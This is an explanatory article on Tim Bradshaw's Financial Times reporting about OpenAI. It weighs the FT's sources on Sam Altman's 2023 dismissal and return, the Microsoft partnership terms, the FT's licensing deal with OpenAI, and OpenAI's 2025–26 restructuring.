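# Tim Bradshaw's Financial Times reporting on OpenAI

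## Tim Bradshaw, the Financial Times and OpenAI's structure

Tim Bradshaw is the global technology correspondent of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. Since 2023 he has reported, usually with colleagues, on OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. His articles cover its alliance with Microsoft, a proposed investment by the chip maker Nvidia, and a device that OpenAI set out to build with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. OpenAI is hard to report on because a charity controls it, much of the important information about it is in private contracts, and until a restructuring in October 2025 its investors held rights to a limited share of profits instead of ordinary shares. Reporters have had to rely on insiders, corporate documents and the companies' own statements, and some of these sources deserve more trust than others.

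### Bradshaw's beat

Bradshaw joined the FT in April 2008. He had previously covered technology and telecoms companies at Investors Chronicle and, before that, spent nearly three years writing about corporate IT at Information Age, according to Talking Biz News. He has a history degree from Durham. He started at the FT as digital media correspondent, when Twitter and Facebook were still working out how to make money. According to *Tim Bradshaw*, a speaker biography from the SXSW London festival, he moved to California in 2012 as the paper's lead reporter on Apple and also covered Uber, Airbnb, self-driving cars and virtual reality. An earlier SXSW London biography adds that he covered Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and reported from Los Angeles.

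He returned to London in 2018. He now covers subjects from chips and AI infrastructure to video games and regulation, and he still had that beat in June 2026, judging by London Tech Week's *Tim Bradshaw*. He also contributes to the FT's comment pages, and his opinions belong there rather than in his news articles. A quotation in a news article is the speaker's view.

OpenAI does not appear in the SXSW biography. Bradshaw probably came to cover it through the companies connected to it. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips, which Nvidia sells. Ive worked at Apple throughout the years when Bradshaw covered the company from California. Web Summit's *Tim Bradshaw* also lists global investors such as SoftBank among his subjects, and SoftBank later became one of OpenAI's largest backers.

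### The articles that carry his name

Bradshaw's name stands on at least three FT articles about OpenAI:

- **December 2023**, with Madhumita Murgia, George Hammond and Camilla Hodgson: how the Microsoft alliance works and what Microsoft's $13bn had bought. The opening is available in OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*.
- **September 2025**, with George Hammond and Stephen Morris: Nvidia's proposed investment in OpenAI.
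- **October 2025**, with Cristina Criddle, Michael Acton and Ryan McMorrow: technical problems with the Ive device.

The FT has published far more about OpenAI than this. In November 2023, days before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Murgia reported under her own name alone that Altman was hoping for more money from Microsoft. None of the three shared articles dates from the week of the dismissal, and the last of them came out some weeks before OpenAI completed its restructuring. Credit for the FT's news reports on those two events therefore belongs to the paper, or to the colleagues who signed them.

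*OpenAI, Jony Ive struggle with technical details on secretive new AI gadget* (Bradshaw, Criddle and colleagues, 2025) was reprinted by the technology site Ars Technica on 6 October 2025. The byline lists Bradshaw first, "in London", followed by three other names. Nobody outside the FT can tell who found the sources, who spoke to them or who wrote the sentences. Bradshaw may have led the work, but being named first doesn't establish that. The technology writer M.G. Siegler credited all four when he quoted the article's opening, which is the safe way to do it.

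Headlines are even further removed from Bradshaw because editors usually write them, so it would be a mistake to infer his judgement from their verbs. OpenAI and Ive "grapple with technical issues" in the headline Siegler quoted and "struggle with technical details" in the Ars Technica reprint.

### How much weight each kind of evidence bears

The December 2023 article opens with a change OpenAI made to a web page. OpenAI had described Microsoft as a "minority owner", but over one weekend it changed the wording to say that Microsoft held only a "minority economic interest", meaning a right to some of the profits without ordinary ownership. The evidence for this change is very strong by the standards of business reporting, because anyone with a saved copy of the old page can check it, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI changed the wording. British competition officials had said the week before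 that they were preparing to investigate the alliance. The timing suggests a link, but that is an inference.

Statements from people are harder to assess. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), published in The Irish Times, is an example from the FT's wider coverage. It quotes OpenAI on the record as saying that the companies' renegotiated contract "keeps the partnership, but removes the bottlenecks". Microsoft's side came from an unnamed "person familiar with Microsoft's position", who complained that the "saga had been going on for too long" and was glad to be rid of "the constant drama".

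OpenAI has to stand behind its on-the-record statement because anyone can quote it back later. That is a real check on outright falsehood but not on favorable framing, and companies seldom volunteer damaging information on the record. The unnamed person gives a franker picture of the mood at Microsoft. However, the FT knows who that person is and its readers don't, so they can't judge what the person knew or stood to gain.

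They can guess, however, because the "we" in "We don't have to worry" suggests someone inside Microsoft or working for it. If so, the remark looks more like Microsoft's unofficial line than a leak. Microsoft may also have had reasons to sound relieved that week. A trial was opening in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Microsoft of "aiding and abetting" a breach of trust by OpenAI.

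The subject an unnamed source discusses matters as much as who the source is, because descriptions of someone's character mostly can't be proved right or wrong in the way a sum of money or a date can. Roger Alton told Press Gazette when he edited the Observer that much unattributed negative opinion about people can be disregarded, but that a large volume of it made him think there was something to substantiate. He also said that many stories would never come about if people could not stay anonymous. Both remarks apply to OpenAI. Several sources making the same claim are better than one, provided that they did not all hear it from the same colleague.

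Some companies decline to comment. Another journalist told Press Gazette that his paper's rules required reporters to put allegations to the person or company concerned and to print the response, "even when it's no comment". A printed "no comment" is therefore evidence that the reporters asked, but it neither confirms nor denies the story. Companies decline to comment on both accurate and inaccurate stories, often as a matter of routine.

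### The FT's own deal with OpenAI

The newspaper also has a potential conflict of interest because it does business with OpenAI. On 29 April 2024 the FT announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which published its own announcement, *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). The agreement allowed ChatGPT to show users attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links, and allowed OpenAI to use FT journalism to improve its models. The two companies would also develop AI products for FT readers together. The FT was already paying OpenAI as a customer, having bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, for all its employees earlier that year.

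The deal was not exclusive on either side. OpenAI had already signed deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024). The month before the FT deal, the newspaper had launched a test version of a search tool for subscribers, which Tech Edition reported ran on Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The companies did not disclose the price or length of the deal, according to Mobile World Live. The only figure in circulation comes from City AM's *OpenAI*, which says OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations up to $5m a year. That is a general range, and the FT may have received a very different amount.

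The FT said little about editorial independence that day. John Ridding, chief executive of the FT Group, said the FT was "committed to human journalism, as produced by our unrivalled newsroom". The safeguards he mentioned were to protect the FT's "content and brand". He made no promise in the announcement about how the paper would report on OpenAI.

The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024), dated January of that year, requires all editorial staff and contributors to act in a way that reinforces the paper's reputation for "accuracy, independence, integrity, honesty and authority", and it has a separate part on conflicts of interest. The corresponding sentence in the *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2021) had a shorter list that did not include independence. The code therefore mentioned independence explicitly before the deal, but as a general rule for journalists rather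 than a commitment about one business partner.

The deal is a tie to keep in mind, but there is no evidence that it changed the FT's coverage. Bradshaw's Microsoft article came out four months before the deal. His two 2025 articles came out after it, and OpenAI is unlikely to have asked for the one about the Ive device. However, three articles are too few for a before-and-after comparison, and readers never see the stories that editors reject.

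### Why a charity controls the company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes OpenAI as later saying that they had seen "no clear path in the public sector". As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to sell. By 2019, its leaders had realised that their research would need very large sums, according to Confino (2023) in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped what those investors could earn, and left the charity in charge. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that part of the aim was to "keep close control over the social implications of this technology".

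The charity's purpose concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the FT has described as software as intelligent as humans. In 2023 OpenAI gave its mission as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's account of its 2025 restructuring, omits the word "safe" and gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI still mentions safety when it explains the mission, but a scholar writing in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reads recent changes at the company as a signal that profit now ranks above the safety of its products. Neither version of the mission includes a test for safety or benefit, so a great deal depends on who judges them.

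In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from the company, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, lists the board's powers. A majority could add or remove directors. The board also decided whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI. This mattered because AGI would belong to the nonprofit under the rules of the time, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. The board could also dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. Microsoft had invested $13bn but had no seat. A majority required four votes, and there were four directors besides Altman and Brockman. Brockman took no part in the meeting that removed Altman, according to Fan and Nguyen's law review article.

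Confino wrote that this board "answers to no one", which is a slight overstatement. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's leaders had a legal duty to advance the charitable purpose, and that state attorneys general could enforce it. That check had some effect. In 2025 OpenAI said it had decided to leave the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

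The other limit on the board's power in 2023 was practical. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on, and the staff were free to leave. Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit.

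## Accounts from insiders: Sam Altman's removal and return

The FT's fullest account of that week is a long narrative that The Irish Times republished as *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*, with an FT copyright line but no reporter's name. The website Today in the Markets reposted an earlier version, *Board battles over OpenAI’s future exposed by Sam Altman sacking*, also without a byline. Another FT account of the crisis is by George Hammond, Camilla Hodgson and Madhumita Murgia. Bradshaw's name is on none of them, so they are credited here to the FT.

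### Five days in November

Late on Thursday 16 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told Altman that the board wanted to talk to him at noon the next day. On Friday Altman joined a Google Meet video call with Sutskever and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and they dismissed him. OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, the chairman, wrote on X that the call took place only 30 minutes before the announcement. Fortune's *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) is timed at 3:40pm in New York, or 12:40pm in San Francisco, which is consistent with Brockman's account.

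The directors had warned only Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, because they wanted her to take over as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers left the same day.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo about the dismissal. Investors, led by Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive, were already pushing the board to reverse it. Vinod Khosla, another investor, said publicly that he would back any new AI company Altman started. Some of the people pressing for Altman's return expected a deal by that night. But the talks continued through Sunday, an informal deadline passed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-game streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,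 then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research team.

By the end of Monday, 97 per cent of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and took Altman back. Late on Tuesday (22 November in London), OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for his return. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, would lead a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman did not rejoin it.

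### What the FT had on paper

Very little of this account comes from documents. The FT had OpenAI's public statements, posts on X and Lightcap's memo. Even the 97 per cent figure came from unnamed "people with direct knowledge", though the FT later reported the exact count of 747 signatures, which gives the same percentage. Other counts differ too slightly to affect the account.

The memo is the best document of the week. The FT saw it and quoted it in a report that survives as Today in the Markets' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ousted over ‘breakdown in communication’, memo says*. Lightcap told staff that the board's decision was not a response to "malfeasance" and had nothing to do with the company's finances, business, safety work, or handling of security and privacy. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The FT's long narrative repeated the point about malfeasance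 and business impropriety but dropped the word "safety". This cut was unfortunate because the narrative attributes much of the crisis to disagreement over safety.

There are also reasons to doubt Lightcap's denial. He was not a director, and he wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise", so he had probably learned whatever he knew about the board's reasons in the previous day. He also had to calm worried staff and protect a share sale that would have valued OpenAI at $86bn.

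The FT's unnamed sources gave three explanations for Altman's removal. One person said directors were concerned about his attempt to raise as much as $100bn for a new chip company from investors in the Middle East and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. (The long narrative puts the sum at "tens of billions".) People familiar with the company described a widening split between those who wanted to release products fast and those who put safety first. Someone with direct knowledge of the board's thinking said there was "no one big problem" and that the board "reached the point where they couldn't believe what Sam told them".

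Only that last person described how the directors reached their decision. The others described things that worried people at OpenAI, which might or might not have led to a dismissal.

The rest of the narrative relies heavily on investors. An investor described the "vigil-like atmosphere" in the office. An investor also said the directors had to either risk destroying the company or find a compromise that put Altman back in charge. Investors would naturally see it that way, since they stood to lose a great deal of money if the board held firm, and the FT had only one source from the board's side to balance their accounts.

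The article also changed as events developed. Its explanation of the crisis dates from the weekend, before the board gave in. The Irish Times headline quotes a partner at a venture firm that had backed OpenAI. In the earlier version, the partner was reacting to "the weekend's events", but in the Irish Times the same words follow the news of Altman's return, so the partner seems to be judging the whole five days.

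### Safety against profit?

The FT's central point was that OpenAI's structure, which was supposed to shield its directors from commercial pressure, ironically set off a crisis that exposed them to it. The FT then explained the split through personalities, describing Altman as "restless and irrepressibly ambitious" and Sutskever as a "thoughtful" and "more deliberative" scientist who had warned that superhuman AI might lead to human extinction.

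The FT called Toner and McCauley adherents of effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how they can do the most good. Many followers regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity's long-term future. A few days later, an FT feature reposted as Today in the Markets' *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* made the weaker claim that the two women "have connections to" the movement. Effective altruism can't explain the vote by itself, because dismissing Altman took four directors and the FT linked neither D'Angelo nor Sutskever to the movement.

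The feature contains the FT's strongest case for a clash between safety and profit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI's founders had recognised the danger of the commercial impulse and had now "succumbed" to it. The FT also cited a recent paper co-written by Toner, which it read as an implicit criticism of Altman for releasing ChatGPT without detailed safety testing. But Russell was an outsider giving his opinion, and Toner's paper predated the dismissal, so neither is evidence of why the four directors voted to remove Altman.

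An FT opinion piece, Today in the Markets' *OpenAI's turbulent weekend*, used Altman's word "tribe" to divide the company into a safety side led by Sutskever and a commercial side, and judged that the safety side appeared to have won the weekend. The FT's news reporters never went that far. They described the worry that Altman was moving too quickly, then added that the board had still not told investors and others why it had fired him so abruptly. The reporting supports the view that the company was divided over speed and safety, but not the claim that this division caused the dismissal.

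### What the directors said they had seen

Altman agreed to an outside investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. The law firm WilmerHale held dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the lawyers blamed the removal on a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. They ruled out concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

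This supports what the FT's source said about the board's thinking and counts against reading the removal as simply a dispute over safety. But the summary doesn't explain what had destroyed the trust. The New Yorker later reported that OpenAI never released a written report. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the findings, but a person involved disputed that.

The lawyers found that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Read literally, this means only that the directors were free to dismiss him or keep him, though Gerut took it to mean that they should not have fired him. Taylor, responding for OpenAI, said the new board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Altman regained his board seat that day.

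Toner supplied part of the missing account in May 2024, in an interview with The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that, according to Toner, the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

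Toner said all four directors had decided that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", which is almost exactly what the FT's unnamed source had said six months earlier. This shows that the FT reported the board's position accurately. The two accounts may not be independent, because the source could have been one of the four directors or someone they had briefed.

Toner's account also changed the significance of her paper, which the FT had treated as a sign of tension over safety. She said the paper angered Altman because it compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, and that he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By then the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him. Toner had lost her seat in the dispute and had a strong reason to justify her actions, so her account needed support from others.

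Some of that support came from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, whose 2025 book drew on insiders' accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also run a test of GPT-4 in India without getting the committee's sign-off, and Altman did not mention it to the directors. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175m OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

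Hagey's account corrects the FT's description of Murati as a close Altman lieutenant whom the directors merely tipped off. According to Hagey, Murati had told directors of her doubts about Altman's leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever had begun to document his conduct. Murati then changed sides. She and other executives told the board they would all quit unless it explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes, and both she and Sutskever signed the staff letter. Sutskever's signature fits badly with the FT's long narrative, which sets his caution against Altman's ambition and doesn't mention that he signed.

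In May 2026, Murati testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but her account closely resembles the one about the Microsoft committee, in which Altman also reportedly claimed an approval that nobody had given.

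The New Yorker had published the most extensive investigation a month earlier. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, interviewed more than 100 people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also obtained memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. They described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", in a passage quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

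Sutskever's memos are particularly useful because he compiled them for the board in 2023, before anyone had to defend the dismissal. They still argued only the case against Altman, and Amodei's notes date from his time at OpenAI, which ended well before the crisis. Tech Brew read the investigation as the story of a safety mission giving way to commercial pressure. That may be a fair history of the company, but why the board acted on one Friday in November is a separate question.

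The quarrel about honesty was still partly about safety. Several of the alleged falsehoods concerned whether products had passed safety checks, and a board whose main duty was to see that AI benefited humanity couldn't do that job on bad information. There is less evidence that the quarrel was about profit. Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand "the pressure of profit incentives", but they drew that lesson afterwards.

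### Microsoft's weekend

A person familiar with the situation told the FT that Microsoft learned of the dismissal only "minutes" before the public did. The paper's first analysis, Today in the Markets' *OpenAI schism leads to Sam Altman’s ousting*, reported that Microsoft received no more explanation than OpenAI gave everyone else. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft still had full access to OpenAI's technology, while the company worked privately to get Altman back.

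Microsoft's most effective move was its job offer, which gave it a kind of power that OpenAI's structure had denied it. According to the FT's timeline, Microsoft was willing to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow Altman. More than 700 people would have struggled to find new jobs in the same week, so the offer made the threat in their letter believable.

Microsoft probably gained more from offering to hire OpenAI's staff than it would have from hiring them. The FT pointed out in Today in the Markets' *How Microsoft’s reliance on OpenAI became a threat* that absorbing the staff would have been expensive and might have attracted regulators' attention. An unnamed Google executive told the paper that regulators ought to be concerned. That remark carries little weight because Google competes with Microsoft for the same customers, but the regulatory risk was real.

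Nadella testified in court in May 2026 that the board never gave him a specific answer when he asked why Altman was fired. "It was amateur city as far as I'm concerned", he said. His testimony, reported in the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'*, confirms the FT source's claim that Microsoft was not kept informed. It does not show whether the directors had good reasons, and Nadella agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive. He also had an interest in making his support for Altman look reasonable, because Musk was suing Microsoft too.

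The trial also showed how anxious Nadella had been about depending on OpenAI. "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft," he wrote to colleagues in 2022. IBM had hired Microsoft, then a small software company, in the 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew it. The FT's 2023 analysis had described the same dependence from the outside.

Sutskever testified later the same day. He said the process had seemed rushed, that the directors lacked experience in such matters and that they had received poor legal advice. WilmerHale had also found that the directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise OpenAI and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. This evidence puts some of the blame on the directors rather than on OpenAI's structure, which the FT had blamed. OpenAI's rules let four directors dismiss Altman without consulting investors, but did not require them to hurry or to refuse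 to explain themselves afterwards. Sutskever also revealed that the independent directors had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He told the court he had been "not excited" about the idea because it "would kill a dream".

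## Contracts and corporate records: Microsoft's stake and the restructuring

Nadella's worry about depending on OpenAI raises the question of what Microsoft had bought. In December 2023 Bradshaw and three colleagues tried to answer it in *How Microsoft's multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*, the article that OODA Loop excerpted. The companies kept their contract confidential, so the reporters pieced its terms together from OpenAI's website, an old blog post and people familiar with the deal. Official documents have since confirmed most of what they wrote and added details they missed.

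### The wording on the website

When OpenAI replaced "minority owner" with "minority economic interest", the page still showed June as its last update. OpenAI confirmed the edit and said that the new wording clarified Microsoft's position and that the underlying agreement had not changed. On Friday 8 December, the day the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on the alliance, Microsoft had said that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to a share of profits.

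The distinction hardly mattered in Britain, although the December 2023 article suggested it might prove crucial for competition authorities. The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), explains that UK merger law is concerned with who can influence or determine a company's commercial policy, whatever legal form the influence takes. Microsoft conceded during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, even though it owned no ordinary shares.

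### The terms, one by one

People familiar with the deal told the FT that Microsoft had committed up to $13bn, including $10bn announced in January 2023. The CMA confirmed the total, listing $1bn in July 2019, a redacted amount in March 2021 and $10bn in January 2023. Subtraction puts the redacted amount at about $2bn. The FT appears to have counted Microsoft's spending on data centres towards the total, so OpenAI probably didn't receive the full $13bn in cash.

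The FT's sources said Microsoft was entitled to up to 49 per cent of the profits of one OpenAI subsidiary. Other reports had suggested for months that Microsoft could end up owning 49 per cent of OpenAI itself. No investor held conventional shares, and people buying into a $1bn sale of existing stakes at that time would get the same kind of limited profit right. Microsoft's statement supports the point about ownership, but the percentage comes only from unnamed people. The CMA's published text does not give the figure, and The Decoder was still qualifying it with "reportedly" in October 2025.

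**The chain of entities.** This part came from OpenAI's website:

1. Microsoft's profit right was in a "capped profit" subsidiary.
2. A holding company owned most of that subsidiary. Employees and other investors had stakes in the holding company.
3. A charity, run by OpenAI's board, controlled the holding company.

The article describes the holding company as owned by employees and investors and then as owned by the charity, which is a little confusing. The CMA's account is clearer. The charity wholly owned a separate company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the business. Investors could therefore have a large claim on the profits but almost no say in how OpenAI earned them.

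OpenAI (2019), in a post called *OpenAI LP*, capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the charity. It expected lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated each investor's cap separately. The 100-times cap never applied to Microsoft, which was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". The CMA confirmed that Microsoft's returns were capped but did not publish the multiple.

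Unnamed people told the FT that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, that the licence excluded AGI, and that only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft had publicly indicated the exclusion in 2019, when it said it would commercialise technology short of AGI. The CMA confirmed the licence and the exclusion, and said OpenAI kept identical rights. The FT could not find out how long any exclusivity would last. Microsoft (2025) later said in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI* that the contract ran through 2030.

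After Altman's return, Microsoft was to get a non-voting observer on the charity's board. According to the CMA, Microsoft had that right from December 2023 to July 2024.

### A source on Microsoft's influence

A person "close to the leadership's deliberations" told the FT that some OpenAI executives had felt pressed by Microsoft to commercialise faster. Microsoft, this person said, was keen to release AI products, lead the field and "make money". The same person seems to have thought the observer role would be good for OpenAI's governance, because people would expect things to "be done by the book". The article attributes that remark to "this person", which points back to the source of the earlier comments.

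The CMA's evidence is stronger for the claim that Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI than for the claim that this pressure sped up releases. The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. In one case from early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. That looks more like Microsoft holding OpenAI back than speeding it up. But the CMA redacted a lot, and the redacted documents could well show Microsoft demanding faster releases.

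The same person said that everyone realised an actual board seat for Microsoft "would be a non-starter". The FT seems not to have known that Microsoft once had the right to one. According to the CMA, the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the charity's board. Microsoft never did, and the January 2023 agreements removed the right. Ten months later, the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

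### What 49 per cent of the profits would pay

A profit right differs from a shareholding. Suppose the subsidiary has $1bn of profit to distribute every year, and an investor who put in $1bn has a right to 49 per cent of it. The investor would receive $490m a year until the payments totalled $2bn, twice the investment.

The investor receives $490m a year. That comes to $1.96bn after four years, so it receives only the last $40m in the fifth. After that, its share goes to the charity.

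Now suppose the investor instead holds 27 per cent of the company's shares. If the company pays out the same $1bn as a dividend, the investor gets $270m. That is less at first, but the payments have no cap, and by the eighth year they total more than $2bn. Even if the company paid no dividend, the investor could sell the shares at a price that reflects profits expected far into the future.

Microsoft's earlier 49 per cent and later 27 per cent are percentages of different things, so it would be wrong to say its stake fell from one to the other. The actual profit rights were also less dependable than the example suggests. The reporters could not establish how or when OpenAI would pay investors, and under the 2019 rules only directors with no financial stake could vote on payouts.

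### How the antitrust inquiries ended

The FT predicted that the British and American inquiries would depend on whether Microsoft's influence had recently grown. This was right about the British inquiry, in which the CMA examined whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it, and concluded that it had not.

The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows a formal launch on 4 March 2025 and a decision the next day, although officials had been gathering evidence for 15 months. Officials found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not dictate what it did. For example, Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it.

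The decision concerned jurisdiction and did not clear the alliance of competition concerns. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's computing power, some of which were only six weeks old. It might have decided differently a year earlier. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but later supplied examples of Microsoft using its leverage.

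In the United States, a source told the FT that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into the investment but had not opened a formal investigation. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff study of several such alliances. The FTC warned that these alliances might affect access to inputs such as computing resources, but its staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. It isn't clear whether the FT's source was referring to this study.

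### From a plan for independence to a new shareholding

In December 2024 OpenAI's board announced a plan to turn the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Under Altman's original proposal, the business would also have given the charity a large block of shares in exchange for independence, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. Investors had made tens of billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring, and the round led by SoftBank required OpenAI to finish it by the end of 2025.

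In May, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that it would drop the independence part of the plan but keep the conversion to shares. Microsoft still had to agree, and negotiations continued until the autumn.

OpenAI (2025) published the result on 28 October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft received roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI Group, worth about $135bn. Without the dilution from recent funding rounds, its share would have been 32.5 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 per cent and kept control, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. In return, it lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts,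 although OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Beatrice Nolan (2025) called the panel a win for Microsoft because the company had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape the contract. An analyst she quoted pointed out that Microsoft was struggling to meet OpenAI's demand for computing anyway, which made exclusivity easier to give up.

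Six months later the companies loosened the deal again. OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

| | December 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Reportedly up to 49% of one subsidiary's profits, capped | About 27% of shares, uncapped | Remains a major shareholder |
| Technology licence | Exclusive, AGI excluded | Exclusive until AGI; model and product rights through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
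| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | AGI clause scrapped, according to the FT |
| Cloud | Microsoft only | API (developer access) on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| Revenue sharing | Each pays the other | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030, up to a total cap |

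The FT's report on the April deal, which The Irish Times reprinted without a reporter's name, adds details from unnamed sources. OpenAI's payments were 20 per cent of its sales revenue, including sales through rival clouds. The deal would probably let OpenAI go ahead with a $50bn arrangement with Amazon that Microsoft had considered suing over. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the FT that the company had traded its exclusive rights for "certainty".

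Some of the FT's report doesn't match the documents. It said Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence *after* 2032, but both companies announced a licence *through* 2032. One source thought the cap on payments was likely to be annual, which is hard to reconcile with the announced "total cap". The FT also said the AGI clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. That was a danger in 2023, but the October 2025 agreement had already secured Microsoft's access to models built after AGI. By April the clause mainly threatened Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods.

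The report also puts Microsoft's stake at $135bn and OpenAI's value at $852bn. Both figures could be current only if Microsoft's share had dropped to about 16 per cent. More likely, the $135bn figure dates from October.

### Did the restructuring weaken the safety mandate?

OpenAI's argument for the change was largely about money. In his May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. He thought profit caps had suited a world in which one AGI project might dominate, but no longer made sense with many strong competitors. In the announcement of the completed restructuring, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argued that the charity would now have major resources before AGI arrived. The charity held shares worth about $130bn and committed $25bn to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

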